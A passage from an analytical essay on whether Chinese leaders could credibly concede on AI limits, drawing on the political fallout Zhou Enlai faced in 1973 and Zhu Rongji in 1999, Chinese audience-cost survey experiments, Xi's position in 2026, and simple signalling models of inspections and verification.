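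The president's party may matter most. Several of the people who attacked Sanders were Republicans, and Bessent was in the cabinet, so they could hardly accuse their own administration of surrender in June. Democrats had little reason to do so either, because many of them wanted more government control over AI. If a Democratic president had ordered the same withdrawal, Republicans would have had strong reason to call it a gift to Beijing, even if that president had long been hostile to China.

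The talks with China allow a fairer comparison than the withdrawal does, because the April panel and Trump's first discussions both involved little more than talking. Bessent condemned Sanders in April for inviting the Chinese experts, but in November he praised an understanding on military AI that Trump had reached with Xi. The change is striking, but Bessent works for Trump and could hardly have criticized the understanding.

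Wicker's reaction is better evidence, because he was willing to say in the Senate that Trump should not have invited Xi. His hope for progress on AI suggests that some hawks do not object to AI talks as such, at least when a Republican president conducts them. The summits and the June order do not show whether he would be as patient with a Democrat, or with a Republican who proposed to slow American laboratories.

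## What Chinese leaders risk by conceding: Zhou, Zhu and Xi

Xi Jinping accepted the same AI terms as Donald Trump in 2026, and he had no opposition party to call him weak. But dealings with Washington have badly hurt Chinese leaders before. Zhou Enlai, who negotiated Richard Nixon's visit, was denounced for more than two weeks in late 1973. Zhu Rongji lost much of his authority in 1999 after offering the Americans a trade deal. Both men were premiers, who run the government but rank below the party's leader, and in both cases that leader had set the policy.

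### Zhou Enlai, 1973

Secretary of State Henry Kissinger visited Beijing from 10 to 14 November 1973. Shi (2006) draws on the declassified American record in *1973年基辛格訪華與「幫周會議」風波*, a study of the visit and its aftermath. Kissinger told Zhou that Leonid Brezhnev had said the Soviet Union and the United States shared a duty to stop China becoming a nuclear power. On the last night, Kissinger offered satellite warnings of a Soviet missile attack, a hotline to carry them, and equipment if a war dragged on. Zhou replied the next morning that the warnings would be a great help, but that the cooperation had to stay secret and needed more discussion. He signed nothing and made no concessions on Taiwan.

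Zhou was therefore considering an offer of help, which is not a concession in the usual sense. His accusers called it surrender because it would have put China under American protection.

Two interpreters close to Mao Zedong told him that Zhou had answered Kissinger without asking permission. Mao ordered the Politburo to criticise Zhou, and it met every night from 21 November. Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, led the attack, and one of her allies replaced Zhou as chairman of the meetings. Zhou sat alone in a corner armchair while his colleagues accused him of kneeling to the Americans. They all joined in because Mao required it. Zhou's hands shook, but the interpreters would not let anyone help him write his self-criticism.

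Mao ended the meetings on 9 December. He rejected Jiang's most dangerous charge, that Zhou was impatient to replace him, and said she was the impatient one. Zhou remained premier, but China dropped Kissinger's proposals. According to *The Curse of the “Good Premier”* (Liu, 2025), Zhou was dying of cancer in June 1975 and still writing to Mao of his "tremendous shame and regret". Mao had ordered doctors to withhold surgery that might have prolonged Zhou's life.

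The talks with Kissinger only partly explain the criticism of Zhou. Mao had already ridiculed a foreign ministry paper that Zhou praised that summer, and foreign newspapers had credited Zhou with an opening that Mao directed. Shi thinks Mao's deeper fear was that after his death Zhou would repudiate the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party. Chen (2014), who compared American and Chinese documents, also connects the criticism to the talks on intelligence cooperation. Those talks probably gave Mao an occasion to humble Zhou, whom he already distrusted.

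Witnesses disagree about whether Zhou acted without permission. The diplomat Qiao Guanhua recalled Zhou saying that Mao had agreed, while Mao's secretary recalled that Zhou had reported nothing. Shi believes the secretary. If Qiao was right, Mao punished Zhou for an answer that Mao had approved.

### Zhu Rongji, 1999

Zhu arrived in the United States on 6 April 1999, hoping to settle the terms on which China would join the World Trade Organization (WTO). He offered lower tariffs and wider access to Chinese farm, telecommunications, banking and insurance markets. President Bill Clinton turned him down because he feared Congress would block the deal. American trade officials then posted a 17-page list of China's concessions online. *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith, 1999) suggests that the officials wanted to win over American companies and to stop Beijing from backtracking.

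Zhu had seen the danger and said he was "very worried that the Chinese people may accuse me of trading in principles", according to a transcript kept by the University of Southern California.

The list gave Zhu's critics specific concessions to attack. *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA* (Lai, 2001) names six ministries and a state bureau that feared foreign competition and demanded to know who had decided on the concessions. Leaders of the legislature, headed by Zhu's predecessor Li Peng, also objected. Student demonstrators and internet writers called Zhu a traitor, and others compared his offer to the demands Japan made in 1915 to try to reduce China to a colony. The anger grew after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 8 May, which Washington said was a mistake.

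Zhu remained premier, but by June another official had taken over his reform of state-owned companies. Fewsmith reports that Zhu offered to resign several times and had little authority left.

Accounts differ on whether the party's leader, Jiang Zemin, defended Zhu. Jiang had pushed for WTO membership, and the Politburo had apparently approved broad concessions in February. Some critics, mostly in the military, called Jiang the real traitor. In Fewsmith's account, Li Peng declared support for Jiang at a Politburo meeting soon after the bombing, then accused Zhu of reforming too fast, bypassing Jiang and blaming him for the American trip. Jiang agreed, which left Zhu to take the blame. In Lai's account, Jiang told the Politburo that Zhu had stayed within its limits and that the Politburo was responsible for the results. Jiang could have done both, at different meetings. Both accounts rely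 on what insiders told researchers or journalists.

Jiang also protected himself with tough language. In June the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, compared the United States to Nazi Germany at length. Fewsmith thinks Jiang approved such articles to show the military that he could be as harsh as they were.

The concession survived, and on 15 November the two governments signed an agreement about as favourable to Washington as the April offer. Zhu had met the American negotiators two days earlier to keep the talks going. His political losses did little to persuade Clinton, who changed his mind because American companies complained. Clinton had promised Zhu by 13 April, before the worst of the attacks on Zhu in Beijing, to get China into the WTO that year.

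Zhu suffered mainly because the other side refused his offer and then published it. If a Chinese official offered to let inspectors into data centres, a future US administration could do similar damage by releasing the offer to impress Congress.

### Who can punish an autocrat

Neither Zhou nor Zhu faced voters, but Jessica Weeks, one of the two political scientists who ran the Arctic experiments, argues that most autocrats still answer to someone. Weeks was explaining threats, but the argument about who can remove a leader also applies to concessions. An autocrat is vulnerable when senior officials can coordinate to remove him and would keep their own positions afterwards. This vulnerability works as a signal only if foreign governments can see it.

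Coordinating a plot is hard because an official who moves alone is ruined. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official gains 5 by joining a successful plot, loses 20 by joining a failed one, and gets 0 by staying out. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success, p, satisfies 5p > 20(1 − p), which means p must exceed 80%. If the leader controls the security services and can punish plotters more harshly, so that an official loses 45 by joining a failed plot, p must exceed 90%. Each official must also guess what the others will do, so a small rise in fear can stop a plot that most of them would welcome.

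The men who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB, which he did not control, and nearly all top officials kept their jobs after he fell. Argentina's military junta ousted three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. Joseph Stalin and Saddam Hussein, by contrast, controlled the security services themselves. Weeks found that in military disputes, democracies were no better than most kinds of autocracy at making their threats believed. The exceptions included regimes built around one man, where officials cannot coordinate against him.

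Mao was close to this extreme by 1973. He could start the attack on Zhou, tell each speaker to join in, and stop it when he chose. Jiang had to manage colleagues and generals who might have turned on him, so he bore some risk for the WTO offer, although Zhu bore most of it.

Ordinary citizens can also put pressure on an autocrat. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Chinese leaders signal to foreign governments by allowing or preventing nationalist protests. Allowing protests is risky because they may turn against the government, but stopping them makes the leader look unpatriotic. When Beijing let crowds gather outside the American embassy in 1999, it showed that backing down would be dangerous. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, it prevented such protests, which suggested that it wanted a settlement.

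Conceding carried a real risk for China's leaders in 1999. Two weeks before the bombing, more than 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement had surrounded the leaders' compound, and Fewsmith describes a deep concern that public anger would turn on the government if it seemed to lack resolve.

Preventing a protest is one of the few ways for a Chinese leader to accept political damage at home that foreigners can see. This is hard to do with AI, because a limit on training runs is less likely to provoke protests than a bombed embassy or a disputed island.

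### What Chinese citizens will forgive

Survey experiments in China have tested how far the public would punish a leader for backing down. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, described an imaginary conflict between China and Japan to respondents in 2015. Some of them read a justification for stepping back from the use of force. Four justifications appeared to reduce public hostility:

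- China would impose economic sanctions on Japan instead.
- China is a peaceful nation.
- The United Nations had offered to mediate.
- A conflict would harm China's economic development.

American military threats may have the opposite effect, making people more hostile and retreat harder. Quek and Johnston point out that Chinese leaders may want more options in a crisis, so they have a reason to use such arguments.

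*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two further experiments. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of selected recent events. People then rated how the government was handling its territorial and maritime disputes. They disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, which is an audience cost. But they approved of vague threats that commit the government to nothing, which Weiss and Dafoe call bluster. They also approved more of restraint when they read that holding back now would bring success later.

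*Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports a series of experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults. They disapproved when the government failed to carry out its threats or broke its commitments.

A Chinese leader who wanted to limit AI could adapt most of these justifications. He could present a pause as the act of a responsible power, hold the talks at the United Nations, or say that patience would let China overtake the United States on safer technology. The party controls newspapers and broadcasters and censors social media, so few people would hear a rival account. He would do best not to promise beforehand that China will win the AI race.

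The experiments are a limited guide to AI concessions. They concern territory and military threats, about which Chinese people learn strong views from school onward, but most people probably have weaker views on AI safety. The experiments also measure approval, which matters only if someone can act on it. Public anger hurt Zhu in 1999 because Li Peng used it against him. A leader without a rival at the top could probably ignore a similar fall in approval for some time.

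### Xi and AI

Xi has left little room for such a rival. Liu describes Xi's premier, Li Qiang, as best known for deferring to Xi. In March 2024 the government cancelled the premier's annual press conference, which had been held since the 1980s. In early 2026 Xi purged Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer in the armed forces. Jonathan Czin, who once prepared American officials' meetings with Xi, says on Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that Xi had known Zhang all his life and that their fathers were connected too.

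Zhang's fall should make other generals more cautious about opposing Xi, since even a lifelong connection to Xi did not protect Zhang. By Weeks's reasoning, the purge made Xi safer. But a leader may also purge a general out of fear, and officers who have lost their patrons may be more willing to take risks. Outside observers cannot rule out either reading, and the purge may have had nothing to do with policy towards Washington.

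If a concession went badly wrong, Xi would have more trouble blaming his premier, Li Qiang, than Mao or Jiang had with theirs. Mao could blame Zhou, and Jiang could let Zhu take the criticism, because the premiers had done the negotiating. Xi, however, has met Trump himself and speaks for China on AI.

Xi has not risked much politically over AI in 2026, because the summits' terms required little of either country. At Shenzhen, according to Euronews, he called for cooperation on AI safety and for human control of the technology. A Chinese leader loses nothing by endorsing human control, since the party has always insisted on commanding the army and does not want to hand that command to machines.

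| What Beijing did in 2026 | What China gave up | Visible cost to Xi at home |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to AI talks and an incident channel | Very little | None |
| Called for safety cooperation and human control | Very little, as Xi already favoured both | None |
| Held back purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip | Computing power that Chinese developers wanted | Disagreement among officials |

China had its own reasons to talk. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing for DigiChina, says part of the momentum before the May summit came from Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic released only to a limited group. Chinese officials first dismissed it as hype or as a pretext for shutting China out. They later worried that American companies could build such tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Kyle Chan, speaking on the Brookings programme, says both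 governments also fear that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

These reasons make it easier to believe that Beijing wants a working channel, but they reveal little about whether it would accept limits on its own laboratories. Lee notes that Beijing also sees AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead. Lee expects it to pursue guardrails and faster development together. Czin thinks Beijing's main aim at the May summit was to gain time and relief from American pressure.

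Of the items in the table, only the limits on Nvidia purchases set back Chinese AI, and they were not a favour to Washington. Lee reports that Beijing slowed purchases of the H200 while officials debated whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. Leading Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, especially for work that domestic ones could not do, but security officials would accept them only as a stopgap while China built its own chip industry. Aidan Powers-Riggs, also writing for DigiChina, says it is also a difficulty that the chips come from Taiwan.

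Beijing accepted a slower pace for now, leaving Chinese developers with less computing power than they could have bought, so that Washington could not slow China down later. An American who saw only the result might have taken it for restraint, but Xi's motive was close to the opposite of reassurance. The decision also shows that he can impose a real loss on his own AI industry without evident danger to himself, which would be useful if he ever wanted to do so under an agreement.

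Xi, then, has conceded almost nothing on AI in the sense used for Zhou and Zhu, and there is no sign that what little he has conceded has hurt him politically. Nobody knows how the party would react if he stopped a large training run or let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre. The generals and the security services would have the strongest reasons to object, as Soviet officers did over the Oka missile.

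### How little outsiders can see

Foreign observers misread Zhou's position while his colleagues were attacking him. *Kissinger sees Mao* (1973), a Reuters report in The Press, said observers took Mao's willingness to meet Kissinger as a good sign for relations. Mao turned on Zhou within the week. Early the next year, The New Republic judged Zhou's moderate faction "still predominant", citing Deng Xiaoping's return to the Politburo as evidence. But according to Shi, Deng had pleased Mao by speaking against Zhou at the secret meetings. The CIA's *Chinese Affairs*, written after a party congress in August 1973, considered whether a new campaign against Confucius was aimed at Zhou or Jiang Qing and thought Jiang Qing more likely, but the campaign later turned against Zhou.

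Researchers had somewhat better information in 1999 than in 1973. In June several people told Fewsmith that some ministries had not been involved in preparing the WTO offer, but in October others contradicted them. The official press was also more open. O'Neill reported in the *South China Morning Post* that soon after Zhu's trip it was discussing what WTO membership would cost state companies.

Foreigners struggle to interpret even public events in China. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* surveyed experts across the region about a hypothetical crisis. When the two governments handled it in private, the American experts were the most confident that China would back down. When the scenario included Chinese public opinion, experts from the United States, Britain and Australia were more likely than those from six Indo-Pacific countries to conclude that China was resolute.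 In Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Vietnamese observers tended to treat online nationalism as a bluff but took street protests more seriously. The report concludes that Beijing has little control over how foreigners interpret Chinese public anger.

This matters because a hidden cost is a poor signal. Return to the leader who values a sincere thaw at 10 or a deceptive one at 6, and suppose that offering AI limits costs him either 2 or 8 at home. He knows which, but the rival does not. If the cost is 2, both types make the offer, and if it is 8, only a sincere leader does. With q as the chance the rival gives to the higher cost, and a starting belief of 30%, the rival's belief after an offer is:

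belief = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − q))

If the rival puts the probability of the high cost, q, at 90%, its belief rises to 81%. When q is 50%, the belief rises to 46%, and when q is 10%, it barely moves, reaching 32%. A Chinese leader could therefore take a serious risk for an AI agreement and get almost no credit for it, because Americans assumed he was safe.

He could tell them, but they would have the same reason to doubt him as they had to doubt Soviet claims about Brezhnev. Letting critics speak in public would be more convincing, though it would also help the critics organise.

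### How a safe leader could show sincerity

If Xi can concede safely, he has an advantage over Trump, because he could carry out an agreement without a Senate vote or an election. As with Trump's talks, though, an insincere leader could make the same offer. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, says in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem, so Washington is unlikely to assume that Xi is sincere.

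His evidence would have to come from losses that do not depend on Chinese politics. Inspections are the clearest example. Suppose a sincere leader who admits inspectors loses 1, in secrecy, but a deceiver would lose 9, because they would probably find a hidden training programme. The sincere leader still gains 9 overall from the agreement, while the deceiver would lose 3 overall and so refuses. This works even if neither man risks anything at home. It works less well if a state can hide its training in a military facility that inspectors never visit.

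Xi could also give up something that foreigners can count. They could see from above that a half-built data centre was idle, but the government might have stopped work for lack of power or money. Committing computing power to a project that both countries run would be harder to attribute to other causes.

A third possibility is to accept dependence on the rival. If China's leading laboratories ran on American chips that reported their location, Washington would know more about Chinese AI and could cut off maintenance or further supplies if Beijing broke an agreement. A government planning to break the agreement would want to avoid such dependence. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 shows how unwelcome it is, and because American export rules have kept changing for years, even a sincere Chinese leader would have good reason to refuse. Congress would probably refuse as well.

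Xi could instead make a small concession first and wait for Washington to respond before going further. As in Kydd's model, the risk would come from the rival, because the United States could exploit each step and harm China, whether or not the step hurt Xi at home. In AI, however, a step small enough to be safe may be too small to show that Xi is sincere, since a leader who planned to cheat later might take it too.

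None of these measures would bind whoever comes after Xi. His control of the party may make his promises reliable while he rules, but it has also left him without an obvious successor whose views Washington could judge.
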